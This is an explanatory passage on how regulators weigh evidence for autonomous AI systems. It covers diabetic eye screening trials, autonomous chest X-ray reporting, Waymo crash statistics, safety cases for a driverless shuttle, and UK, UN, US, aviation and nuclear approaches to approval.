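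The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes, none previously diagnosed with retinopathy, at ten American primary care clinics in 2017. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures for the software after four hours of training. Certified photographers then took wider, three-dimensional images and detailed scans of the same patients. Three readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin decided by majority vote how severe the disease was, without seeing the software's output. An outside contractor locked the software before the trial and prevented the company from accessing it or the results until the end.

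The reading centre produced a usable result for 852 people. The software's outputs for them were as follows.

| Software output | Disease present | Disease absent |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 173 | 65 |
| Cleared | 25 | 556 |
| Image quality too low | 10 | 23 |

These counts give a sensitivity of 87.4% and a specificity of 89.5%. The trial's main estimates were 87.2% and 90.7%, after statistical adjustments that included one for deliberately recruiting high-risk patients. The floor for specificity was 77.5% and the target was 82.5%. Of the 581 people the software cleared, 25 (about 4%) had disease that warranted referral. The software flagged 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease.

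The result depends on what the clinic does with the 33 patients whose images were unreadable. If the clinic sends them home, it misses ten more people with disease, and the service finds 83% of those who have it. If the clinic refers them all, the service finds 88%, but 23 more healthy people see a specialist. A regulator should therefore judge the software together with the clinic's rule for unreadable images. Otherwise a company could raise the software's measured sensitivity by setting it to label difficult images unreadable.

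Another 40 people had no completed reading from Wisconsin. Abràmoff and colleagues tested the worst case by assuming the software was wrong about all of them. Sensitivity fell to 80.7% and specificity to 89.8%, both still above the floors. A regulator can ask for this simple and persuasive check whenever a company leaves out cases.

The people left out of the main analysis were more often over 65 than those included, and about 48% of them had cloudy lenses or lenses that nobody could grade, compared with 10% of those included. The main accuracy figure is therefore less certain for patients with cataracts.

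The trial also shows how much worse a system can perform in clinics than in the laboratory. An almost identical version had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset, ten percentage points higher than in the clinics. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the difference partly to less experienced photographers and a less selected group of patients. The laboratory experts had also judged the same images that the software analyzed, so they could not identify disease that the images didn't show.

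The permission closely matched what the trial had tested. FDA's *De Novo Summary (DEN180001)* limits the system to adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, names the camera that clinics must use, and warns patients not to rely on the system to detect any other disease. The warning matters because a person examining the retina might notice signs of another disease. Eleven people in the trial had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the software flagged only five of them. A regulator should count such incidental findings as part of what is lost when nobody looks at the image.

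### What came after the first authorisation

The FDA's decision created a device category that later products could enter by showing that they were substantially equivalent to one already on the market, though they still needed clinical evidence. According to Innolitics, a competing system, EyeArt, was cleared in 2020 after a 655-person trial in which sensitivity ranged from 92.9% to 100% across groups. Another, AEYE-DS, had to exceed 82% sensitivity and 87% specificity. It reached about 93% and 91% in a 531-person trial, and the FDA cleared it in 2022. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports on three prospective studies of AEYE-DS with more than 1,200 patients in total. Several of the researchers work for its maker.

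These figures don't show that the later systems are better than IDx-DR, because the trials had different patients and photographs. Any system looks more sensitive when tested on a group with more advanced disease. Ranking the systems would require testing them all on the same patients.

Larger studies have used images from routine care. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* reports that EyeArt found 95.7% of the cases that needed referral in 30,405 consecutive screening episodes in England. In *The Value of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening with the EyeArt System*, Bhaskaranand, Ramachandra and colleagues (2019) analysed 101,710 consecutive visits to 404 American clinics. Using consecutive cases prevents researchers from selecting the easy ones. But the American study used existing images and treated human graders' decisions as correct, so it reveals little about errors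 that the graders and the software share. It also doesn't show what happened to patients when the software acted alone.

There is less evidence on that point. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, IDx-DR's maker says that more than 1,000 clinics use the system, but that figure shows demand rather than accuracy. Once no expert reads the images, a clinic won't have the information needed to find the software's mistakes unless someone deliberately checks a sample.

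### Normal chest X-rays in Europe

European rules allow at least one product to report some chest X-rays alone. Oxipit, which develops AI for medical imaging, received the first CE mark for software that reports X-rays with no abnormality and leaves the rest to radiologists. A CE mark allows a product to be sold in the European market. The software is in class IIb, the second-highest of the EU's main risk classes for medical devices.

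Even with the mark, a hospital in Britain may not use the software in this way, because radiation rules require a human operator to sign the final report. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) explain this requirement in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*. They want it changed, partly because about 330,000 X-rays in Britain have waited more than 30 days for a report.

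Developers can set such software to call an X-ray normal only when its confidence is high. Nash and colleagues cite studies in which it flagged more than 99% of abnormal X-rays but cleared only 28% to 67% of normal ones. In a Danish study at the lower end of that range, the software flagged 99.1% of abnormal X-rays and cleared 28% of normal ones, and only about 28% of all the X-rays were normal. The table applies these two rates to 1,000 X-rays from a hospital with that mix and to 1,000 from a screening programme in which 95% are normal.

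| | Hospital | Screening programme |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal X-rays | 720 | 50 |
| Normal X-rays that the software reports alone | 78 | 266 |
| Abnormal X-rays that it wrongly reports as normal | about 6 | fewer than 1 |
| Share of its "normal" reports that are wrong | about 1 in 13 | about 1 in 590 |

The software would write less than a tenth of the hospital's reports, and about 8% of those would be wrong. It would write more than a quarter of the screening programme's reports, with very few errors. Real results would differ because the two settings also see different kinds of abnormality, but a regulator can't judge an application on a sensitivity of 99% without also knowing how common abnormalities are where the software will work.

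Evidence for software that reports chest X-rays as normal also depends on what "normal" means. Nash and colleagues found no agreed definition. Some studies exclude every chronic change, while others accept minor findings. A wrong report might therefore miss an old rib fracture or a lung cancer, and a criterion that counts these errors equally is of little use. A correct report can also mislead, because a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal, and software that is given only the image can't recommend one.

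Nash and colleagues think hospitals could use software like Oxipit's in the short term if the law changed. The case is strongest for screening healthy people, but the evidence they cite is all from accuracy studies. Results from hospitals where the software already reports alone would be much more useful.

### Why 275 million miles

The rule of three also explains a famous figure about driverless cars. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, asked how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate that they were at least as safe as people. American drivers then caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. If each mile is treated as a case and no one dies, the upper bound on the death rate falls to the human rate when

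3/*n* = 1.09/100,000,000

which gives *n* ≈ 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than 12 years to cover that distance.

This is the easiest case, because it assumes no deaths and requires only that the cars match human drivers. Suppose the cars are really 20% safer and the company wants to prove it. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 55 deaths and the cars about 44. That is roughly the smallest difference that would be statistically significant at the usual standard, so the company would have only about an even chance of proving its case. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety in terms of deaths and injuries by test driving alone before putting the cars on sale.

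Counting more common events means far fewer miles are needed. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a message to an engineering mailing list, Bishop (2016) suggested counting crashes instead of deaths, which would require only about a million miles. He argued that driverless cars would still have the seat belts and airbags that stop many crashes from becoming fatal.

His suggestion made the problem manageable, but it wrongly assumes that driverless cars and human drivers have similar kinds of crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) describes research by Kusano and colleagues in which Waymo's largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections. A count of all crashes understates the benefit if the remaining crashes are milder, and it may hide a new kind of severe crash if one appears.

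### What the driverless crash record shows about injuries

Waymo's cars have now driven far enough for researchers to compare their injury rates with those of human drivers. A peer-reviewed 2025 comparison by Waymo's Kusano and colleagues covered 56.7 million miles without a human driver. It found 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*.

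Teoh and colleagues work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund. Their study is a preprint submitted to a journal. They read descriptions of hundreds of incidents that companies had reported to the federal government and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. The 68% reduction in crashes mentioned earlier comes from this study (95% interval 60% to 75%). For crashes with a nonfatal injury, the reduction was 81% (interval 68% to 89%).

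In more recent figures, Waymo itself reports 82% fewer injury crashes over 271.3 million miles through June 2026 than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death. The second figure implies about three such crashes instead of 58. Even if the human benchmark is exactly right, chance variation means the true reduction could plausibly be between about 85% and 99%.

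The benchmark is not exact, though, and the choice matters a great deal in some cities. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues calculated that human drivers have 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo uses 6.71. Waymo raises its figure to account for injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, and it gives more weight to the dense areas where its cars drive most. In Phoenix, Waymo's figure is only about 1.5 times theirs, so the location adjustment probably accounts for much of the difference in San Francisco. The adjustment is reasonable, since cars that drive downtown should be compared with people who drive there, but a regulator should ask for results with and without it.

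Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the average human-driven vehicle may be old and lack automatic emergency braking, so Waymo's lower accident rate may mainly reflect modern equipment. A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles found that Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than all human-driven vehicles and 90% fewer than the latest models, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Modern equipment therefore explains little of the difference. The reinsurer Swiss Re conducted the study with Waymo, so an independent replication would be valuable.

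Another part of the reduction comes from empty cars. In the study by Teoh and colleagues, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in police-reportable crashes had nobody inside, so fewer people could be hurt. This benefits the public, but it doesn't show better driving, and the benefit could disappear if empty taxis add enough traffic.

The evidence is good enough to conclude that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do on the city streets where they have operated. Studies using different methods all reach this result, although they cover many of the same miles. The evidence is weaker for particular groups and places. In the study by Teoh and colleagues, Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than that of human drivers, but that estimate was based on three crashes, and its uncertainty interval ran from 62% lower to more than three times as high.

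None of this necessarily applies to other companies. Teoh and colleagues could compare only Waymo's rate, because only Waymo publishes the necessary mileage. A regulator can get this data from the other companies by making mileage reports a condition of operating.

Crash statistics also leave out some kinds of harm, such as a car blocking an ambulance without touching it. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Infobae that company dashboards can serve as public relations that play down unusual failures, traffic jams and minor incidents.

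### What it cannot yet show about deaths

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in 50 million driverless miles. That distance is too short to compare deaths with those caused by human drivers, because a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had no fatal crashes about one time in three.

Waymo has since covered almost 275 million miles, but this does not satisfy the original calculation, which requires no deaths. In September 2025 a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car struck him, according to the Arizona newspaper article *Data*. The Waymo car may have done nothing wrong, but the death still counts because the human statistics also include deaths in crashes where the driver was blameless. The miles also come from many versions of the software, so they don't establish the death rate of the version now on the road.

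In the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would have been involved in about six over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. If Waymo's cars had been involved in two, the 95% interval would run from a 96% reduction to a 20% increase, so even this apparently good record could not rule out that the cars were deadlier than human drivers. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* also notes that Waymo lacks the miles to report fatal crashes separately. Waymo's published figures combine deaths with serious injuries, which are far more common.

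The large fall in serious injuries makes fewer deaths likely. But nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the study by Teoh and colleagues happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. The cars may have driven mostly on slow streets, where crashes are less often fatal. A fault that appears only at high speed could cause several deaths without noticeably changing the injury rate. Regulators therefore have to decide whether to permit driverless vehicles before there is enough data to tell whether the vehicles reduce deaths.

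### Simulation, silent running and randomised trials

Simulation lets developers test situations that are too rare or dangerous to test on real roads. Engineers can simulate a child running into the road 10,000 times, vary the light and the speed, and repeat the tests after every update. Kalra and Paddock recommended virtual testing and scenario tests to supplement road testing, according to GlobalSpec.

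Simulated testing has a weakness because engineers choose the situations and build the simulated world. The rule of three still works for random samples from that world, but it bounds the failure rate there, not on real roads. A simulator can reveal that a car fails to stop for a flooded lane only if it includes flooded lanes and represents them correctly. A regulator should ask the developer to use the simulator to predict the results of real tests before running those tests. If the predictions are poor, the regulator should give the simulated miles little weight.

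Silent running, also called shadow mode, tests a system on real cases instead. The system receives live information and makes decisions, but nobody sees or acts on them, and a person does the work as before. The diabetic-eye trial worked much like this, because the clinics never saw the software's output. Silent running exposes a system to missing records, poor images and the actual mix of patients without risking harm from its errors.

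A silent trial, in which software makes decisions that no one acts on, has to include some independent checking, or it measures only how often the software agrees with people. Suppose prescription-renewal software runs silently on 10,000 cases and disagrees with the doctors on 300. Experts can review all 300, but they must also check some of the 9,700 agreements, because reviewing only the disagreements would miss any mistake that the doctors and the software both made. If they check a random 500 agreements and find no errors, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 0.6% on the rate of shared errors, so up to about 58 could remain.

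Running a system silently, so that its decisions are recorded but not carried out, works better for prescriptions than for driving. If the software had braked two seconds before the human driver did, nearby cars would have reacted differently, and the recording can't show how. The developer needs a simulator or a real drive to find out.

A randomised trial goes further by letting the system's decisions take effect for a randomly chosen group of people but not for others. Because the groups are otherwise similar, the trial can show whether the service improves patients' outcomes, including the effects of delays, missed appointments and changes in how staff work. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* reports that in one such trial, ACCESS, autonomous eye screening raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed screening to 100%. An accuracy study could not have measured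 this benefit, although higher completion does not itself show that fewer patients lost their sight.

Randomised trials are poor at detecting rare harms unless they are very large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in harmful renewals from 1% to 0.5%, a trial needs about 4,700 patients in each group. A trial also exposes patients to the system's errors, so a company should normally run the software silently first. For prescription renewal, a sensible sequence would be to test the software offline on known dangerous cases, run it silently with independent checks, and begin a randomised trial only if the silent results meet the acceptance criterion.

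## How a safety case is built and judged: driverless vehicles, aviation and nuclear power

A system can pass every test its regulator sets and still hurt people in use. A trial of prescription-renewal software doesn't show that the clinic will install the next update correctly, or that a doctor will be free to see the patients it refers. A driverless car may travel millions of miles without a serious accident before it meets the fog or failed phone mast that leads to its first. Besides test results, the regulator needs reasons to think that those results will hold in use, and that something else will protect people where they don't.

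A safety case puts those reasons in writing. Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before anyone applied the method to AI, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan's *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). The developer normally writes the case, and an assessor looks for flaws in it.

### A safety case for a driverless shuttle

Suppose a company wants to run an eight-seat driverless shuttle on a short loop between a railway station and a hospital. A remote worker can see through its cameras and tell it to move or stop.

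The case starts with the top claim that the shuttle is acceptably safe to carry passengers on this loop, at up to 15 miles an hour, in daylight and without fog, snow or heavy rain. The route, speed, light and weather conditions are the operating limits. The case also needs to define "acceptably safe", for example as injuring no more people per mile than a careful minibus driver would.

Next, the company lists the hazards, meaning the ways the shuttle could hurt someone. For each hazard, it makes a sub-claim, gives evidence, and states its assumptions.

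| Hazard | Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shuttle hits someone in the road | It stops for anyone in its path | 2,000 staged crossings on a test track, with no failure to stop | People outside the hospital look and behave like those on the track |
| Hard braking throws a passenger to the floor | Braking never exceeds a set force | Measurements from 500 emergency stops | Passengers stay seated |
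| The shuttle blocks an ambulance | It clears the entrance within 30 seconds of a remote worker's instruction | 100 drills with an ambulance | The phone network works and a worker is free |
| Fog comes down during a journey | It detects the fog and pulls into the nearest bay | 50 runs through artificial fog | Artificial fog affects the sensors as real fog does |

The 2,000 staged crossings only show, by the rule of three, that the shuttle fails to stop in fewer than about 0.15% of cases. If people step in front of it ten times a day, a 0.15% failure rate would mean five or six failures a year.

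The company therefore adds a laser scanner that applies the brakes when anything is within stopping distance. The scanner contains no learned software and has worked in all 1,000 tests, so its failure rate is probably below 0.3%. If the scanner and the main software fail independently, then even at the worst-case rates for both, the vehicle would fail to stop only about once in 60 years.

The case should end by listing the remaining doubts. For example, the company might admit that it has never tested how the shuttle responds to a hospital bed being pushed across the road, and say whether it will test this, station a steward there or ask the regulator to accept the risk.

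### Attacking the weak link

A reviewer with limited time should start with the assumption that affects the result most, in this case that the two safeguards fail independently. If the scanner misses even one in ten of the people the main software misses, the estimate changes from one failure in 60 years to one in less than two years.

She would then look for a person both safeguards would miss, such as a patient who has collapsed in the road outside a hospital. The software's training images included hardly anyone lying down, and the scanner's beam runs 50 centimetres above the ground, so it would pass over the patient. The staged crossings used people who were standing or walking, so more tests of the same kind would not have revealed the problem.

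Suppose the company then lays a dummy on the track in various positions, and the shuttle fails to stop in 40 of 200 runs. The sub-claim is false, and the top claim is unsupported until the company fixes the problem. If the company retrained the software, the 2,000 staged crossings would be evidence only about the old version. Adding a second, lower scanner would not change the software, but the shuttle might then brake for leaves and plastic bags, so the company would have to reassess the hazard of passengers falling.

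Several of the shuttle's assumptions concern things outside its software, such as the phone network and control room staffing. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) recommends a whole-system approach. A safety case that covers only the learned model could be entirely correct and still omit the reason the shuttle blocks an ambulance.

### Britain's careful and competent driver

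Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary can authorise a vehicle only if it can travel autonomously, to an acceptably safe standard and with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law. The secretary must also publish safety principles, which must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and for roads that are safer overall than they would be without the vehicles. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* notes that British law already judges human drivers by the "careful and competent" standard.

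*Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation the Department for Transport published in June, contains ten draft principles. For example, vehicles should obey traffic law and the Highway Code, respond to hazards proactively, interact safely with emergency services and drive themselves only within the limits their makers designed them for. The department sets the standard above that of the average driver.

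It considered and rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Early British fleets will be too small to produce statistically significant results, local collision records are unreliable in places, and crash rates become available too late to inform the decision to authorise. These are good reasons, and there is also no crash rate for attentive drivers to use as a baseline.

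The department proposes to assess behaviour instead. For automated lane-keeping, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, defines a careful and competent driver more precisely, as someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. Britain's driving test agency has adapted its examiners' framework for automated vehicles.

Driverless vehicles need a safety case as well as behavioural tests, to find faults that no human driver would have. An examiner who watches a person drive well for an hour can assume that the person would also notice a body in the road, because nearly everyone who drives that well would. The shuttle would have passed the same test and still run over the patient. So it doesn't quite follow, as the department reasons, that a fleet will be as safe as careful and competent drivers if its vehicles behave as those drivers do.

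An applicant will need type approval, which checks the vehicle's design against technical standards, and then authorisation from the transport secretary. The department expects evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads, but it has yet to consult on the details of authorisation. The consultation on the principles closed on September 9, 2026, and the final principles should go before Parliament in 2027, according to the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026). Beyond the Vote (2026), which summarises parliamentary papers, reports that the government expects the full framework by late 2027.

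### The UN regulation

In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for vehicles that perform the entire driving task. The rules come in two texts because countries approve cars in different ways. UN Regulation 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale and recognises other members' approvals. Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026) explains that Global Technical Regulation 26 belongs to a separate agreement, whose members include the United States, and that each member must put the regulation into effect through its own domestic process.

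The manufacturer must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk and is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the manufacturer needs an audited safety management system (its procedures for finding and controlling risks) and must show that its test environments are credible. It must also submit a structured safety case, and monitor and report on how its vehicles perform after sale. Each vehicle must record safety-relevant data. The rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests, according to minutes collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

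This makes the assessor's skill very important. The assessor runs confirmatory tests, and one proposal for the accompanying guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, suggests choosing them with the safety claims in mind. The tests may fall inside, at the edge of or outside the operating limits. An assessor could, for example, lay a dummy in front of the shuttle to test its maker's claim that it stops for anyone. Another proposal would require the manufacturer to find the root cause of any collision during testing and, if its system contributed, to show before approval that it had dealt with the problem.

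The rules have weaknesses. The competence requirements apply only to the authority that grants an approval, so other countries depend on that authority's work. A British paper of September 2026, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, found that some requirements had no provision for assessing them. The guidance is also unfinished, and its drafters hoped to have it adopted in March 2027. One proposal would have manufacturers explain how they determine what a competent and careful driver would do. Two companies could then reach different answers, and the assessor would have to decide whether either described a sufficiently careful driver.

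Regulation 185 was not yet in force in late 2026. A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026) gave member countries six months from July 30 to object, so the regulation can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. It fails only if more than a fifth of them object. UN News had expected it to take effect within about a month of its adoption. A working group has until January 2029 to draft further amendments.

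### California's permits and federal policy

The California Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment to the public. A company that wants to charge passengers also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission. For driverless testing, a company must certify that the vehicle can operate within its stated limits without a driver. It must also have a communication link between the vehicle and remote staff, train those staff, and give the police a plan for dealing with the vehicle. Deployment requires a record of earlier testing.

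A staged permit lets the regulator examine real driving before each step, and neither a laboratory test nor a written argument can replace that evidence. But a company's certification that its vehicle is safe is a conclusion, and the DMV needs the reasoning behind it. Revisions the DMV proposed in 2025 would require a safety case and minimum test mileages. Waymo carries paying passengers under the current permit system. Since July 2026, police officers have been able to send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law.

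The federal government issues no comparable permit. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate defects and require recalls afterward. A vehicle without required equipment, such as certain driver controls, needs an exemption, which normally covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year. A driverless car with ordinary controls can meet the standards without any federal assessment of how well it drives.

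That may change, though slowly. NHTSA's *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment of Automated Driving* announces a replacement for guidance last issued in 2017. The agency will release the new voluntary guidance in draft chapters. Possible topics include safety cases, safety management systems and remote assistance, and comments are open until July 31, 2027. In *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global*, NHTSA also asked the public about the draft global regulation, partly to work out how it might relate to future American rules.

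| | Evidence filed | Who checks it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Simulation, track and road tests; a safety case at type approval | The type approval authority, then the transport secretary | Draft principles; full framework expected by late 2027 |
| UN Regulation 185 | Audited safety management system, safety case and test results | The national authority that grants the approval | Open to objections until the end of January 2027 |
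| California | Certifications, test records, and plans for remote staff and police | The DMV, and the utilities commission for paid rides | In operation, with revisions proposed |
| US federal government | The manufacturer's own certification, then crash reports | NHTSA, mostly after the vehicle is on the road | In operation, with new voluntary guidance in preparation |

Under the British and UN systems, the company explains why its vehicle is safe, while California and the US federal government have more experience of vehicles already on the road. A regulator would want both the explanation and the experience. Britain's draft uses Waymo's American crash record to show what is possible, but acknowledges that the record may not apply to other companies or to British roads.

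### What remote staff may do

Driverless vehicles often have people behind them in a control room, and companies and journalists describe this work loosely. A British working paper from October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, divides it into four kinds:

- **Remote termination.** Staff disable the automated driving until someone lifts the order.
- **Remote fleet management.** Staff observe the vehicles without driving them.
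- **Remote assistance.** Staff give the vehicle information while it continues to drive itself.
- **Remote driving.** A person elsewhere does the driving.

A shuttle blocked by a fallen branch might ask a remote worker whether it may cross the centre line. If she says yes and a cyclist then appears, the shuttle must still stop by itself. A human was in the loop for that one decision, but the shuttle made all the others alone. If she had steered it around the branch, she would have been driving, and delays in the video would have mattered much more, because a vehicle at 25 miles an hour travels more than five metres in half a second.

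The UN regulation refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only remote termination, according to a proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs. What remote staff may do therefore depends largely on national and local rules. California's rules for driverless testing require the remote operator to hold the right class of driving licence. The operator monitors the vehicle and can speak to passengers, and the company may also give the operator the ability to drive or stop it. Britain plans to license operators of journeys with no responsible person on board, who will be generally responsible for problems during the trip.

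A safety case can rely on remote workers to free stranded vehicles only if the company shows that enough staff will be available. It should not rely on them to prevent a collision that will happen in two seconds. Suppose 100 vehicles each need one minute of help per hour. Two workers can just about cope when the requests are spread out, but if a power cut means all 100 vehicles need help at once, the last one waits 50 minutes. Something similar happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when a blackout knocked out traffic lights and Waymo cars stopped in the streets while requests for confirmation piled up.

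According to the British paper, regulators may need new requirements for how a vehicle performs when the expected support doesn't arrive. These requirements should be a priority, because a company can otherwise treat remote staff as a safeguard without ever testing the vehicle with the control room switched off.

### Aviation stops short of letting AI act alone

Certifiers usually look for a rate of about one in a billion flight hours for a failure that could destroy an airliner. By the rule of three, demonstrating this in flight would take three billion hours without such a failure. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying ten hours a day, would need 82 years to fly that many hours.

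Certifiers therefore rely heavily on how engineers specified, built and checked the software, and demand more checks where a failure would be worse. This approach is hard to apply to learned software, which has no complete specification to check against. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has responded by sorting AI into levels by how it shares work with a person, and adding a process it calls learning assurance.

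| EASA level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Improves what the person perceives | Highlights a runway on a pilot's display |
| 1B | Helps the person choose | Suggests an airport for a diversion |
| 2A | Cooperates by carrying out tasks the person has assigned | Flies a chosen diversion while the pilot monitors it |
| 2B | Collaborates with the person towards a shared goal | Works out a new route with the pilot and adjusts it as conditions change |
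| 3A | Decides and acts, but a person can override it | Flies a cargo aircraft with a supervisor on the ground |
| 3B | Decides and acts, and nobody can override it | Flies the aircraft with no means of human intervention |

Learning assurance follows the software from its requirements to the finished aircraft. For software that recognises runways in camera images, the main steps would be:

1. State what the software must do and in what conditions, including the airports, distances, weather and light.
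2. Set requirements for the data, and check that the images are correctly labelled and cover those conditions.
3. Train the model according to a documented plan, then test it on images that the developers kept apart.
4. Convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer, and verify that it still performs as it did before.
5. Test the installed software against the original requirements, and check that every earlier step supports the result.

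The fourth step is easy to overlook. Engineers often compress a model to fit on a smaller computer, and the compressed version can give different answers on a few images. Testing the original model would not reveal these differences.

These steps would reveal that the training data lacked snow-covered runways if somebody had listed snow among the conditions. They can't show that the list is complete. A developer may also follow every step and still produce a poor model, so learning assurance supports the evidence from tests but does not replace it.

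In November 2025 EASA published its first proposed rules for trustworthy AI in aviation, which cover Levels 1 and 2. It planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply that framework to particular fields of aviation. Both leave out Level 3, so a company that wants an aircraft to fly itself does not yet have a route to approval under these rules. EASA left out Level 3 because the methods for it are not ready, not because it found that Level 3 would be less safe than human pilots.

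The levels do not exactly separate reviewed decisions from unreviewed ones, because at Level 2 software may act while the pilot monitors it, and some actions can take effect before she has considered them. EASA's argument for these systems therefore depends on whether pilots notice errors in time. The test-track drivers who hit an obstacle while looking at it are a reason to ask for measurements of whether pilots do.

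### Nuclear regulators prefer to limit the damage

In September 2024 the nuclear regulators of Britain, the United States and Canada published joint principles for AI. The regulators advise developers to consider how serious a failure would be and how much the system does without a person. Existing nuclear safety and security engineering still applies. The principles also cover the people who work with the system, the design of the plant around the AI, the upkeep of data and models, and the documents that support the safety case. The principles are advisory and do not change the law in any of the three countries.

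The regulators doubt that anyone can yet reliably estimate how often a learned component will fail, so they favour plant designs in which its failure does little harm. A very low failure rate is hard to demonstrate. Suppose AI software controls the flow of cooling water, and a wrong setting could damage the reactor. To show from operating experience alone that the software makes such an error less than once in 10,000 years, the operator would need about 30,000 years without one.

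Now suppose a simple circuit shuts the reactor down whenever its temperature passes a limit, and fails once in every 10,000 times it is needed. The AI could make a dangerous error every year, and the expected rate of damage would still be once in 10,000 years. Engineers can establish the circuit's reliability much more easily than the AI's, because they can specify everything the circuit has to do and test it thousands of times.

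The argument fails if one fault can defeat both the AI and the circuit. A sensor that reads too low, for example, might lead the AI to reduce the cooling and also keep the circuit from triggering a shutdown. The reviewer should therefore trace the sensors, power supplies and maintenance staff that the two share, as she did with the shuttle's two safeguards. Frequent shutdowns also cost money and disturb the plant.

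Limiting the consequences works best when a system has a safe state that simple equipment can bring about. A reactor can shut down, and a slow shuttle can usually stop safely, unless it would block somewhere like an ambulance entrance. An aircraft in flight has no such state because it has to keep flying until it lands. Prescription-renewal software can refer a patient to a doctor, but this is safe only if the doctor sees the patient before the tablets run out. When a system has no safe state, the regulator has to rely much more on evidence that the AI itself is reliable, and should demand more of that evidence.

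The method is also weaker for AI that only gives advice. A circuit that blocks dangerous valve settings can't stop a mistaken recommendation to postpone an inspection for a year. The plant then depends on a person recognising the mistake, so a tool with no access to the controls may still need a seeded-error test.

### The doubt that remains

Even a well-built safety case leaves gaps, which safety engineers call assurance deficits. The evidence may not match the claim, as when a company tests a shuttle in artificial fog and claims that it copes with real fog. The list of hazards may be incomplete. The evidence may be unreliable, for example because the simulator that produced it represents wet roads badly. Or the evidence may be sound, but the argument from it to the claim may depend on an assumption that nobody examined.

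Small doubts about sub-claims can add up to a large doubt about the top claim. If a top claim needs ten sub-claims to be true, and an assessor is 95% confident in each, she can be only about 60% confident that all ten are true, assuming the doubts are independent. With 20 sub-claims, that falls to about 36%. An assessor who ticks off sub-claims one at a time can therefore end up much too confident. These figures are not a formula for deciding whether a system is acceptable, because real doubts are often related and one false sub-claim may not make the whole system unacceptable.

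Repeating the same tests helps with only some of these gaps. Another 10,000 runs in artificial fog would not show that the artificial fog resembles real fog, but ten runs in real fog might reveal a difference. An assessor should therefore ask what observation would reduce each important doubt, and reserve repeat tests for doubts about how often a known failure occurs.

Newer end-to-end systems make a safety case harder to build because they use a single AI model for everything from perception to the driving decision. The shuttle's safety case could treat "detects a person" and "brakes in time" as separate claims because separate pieces of software did each job. Japan warned in an October 2026 working paper, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, that end-to-end systems reveal little about how they make decisions, and that investigators may struggle to reproduce an accident or find its cause. Japan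 also listed advantages, including more flexible responses to traffic and less need for detailed maps.

The UN working group has only begun to consider whether end-to-end driving systems need separate rules. Until it decides, an assessor can still ask for tests of the whole vehicle, strict operating limits, and a brake that works independently of the model. But she will have fewer intermediate results to help her locate a fault, and she may not be able to find a single good explanation for a crash. That is a reason to ask for more evidence from an end-to-end vehicle than from an older design with the same crash record.

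### Arguing for a conclusion already chosen

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. A developer who sets out to show that a system is safe will look for supporting evidence and may not look hard for evidence against it. The developer also chooses the claims, runs most of the tests and loses money if the safety case is rejected.

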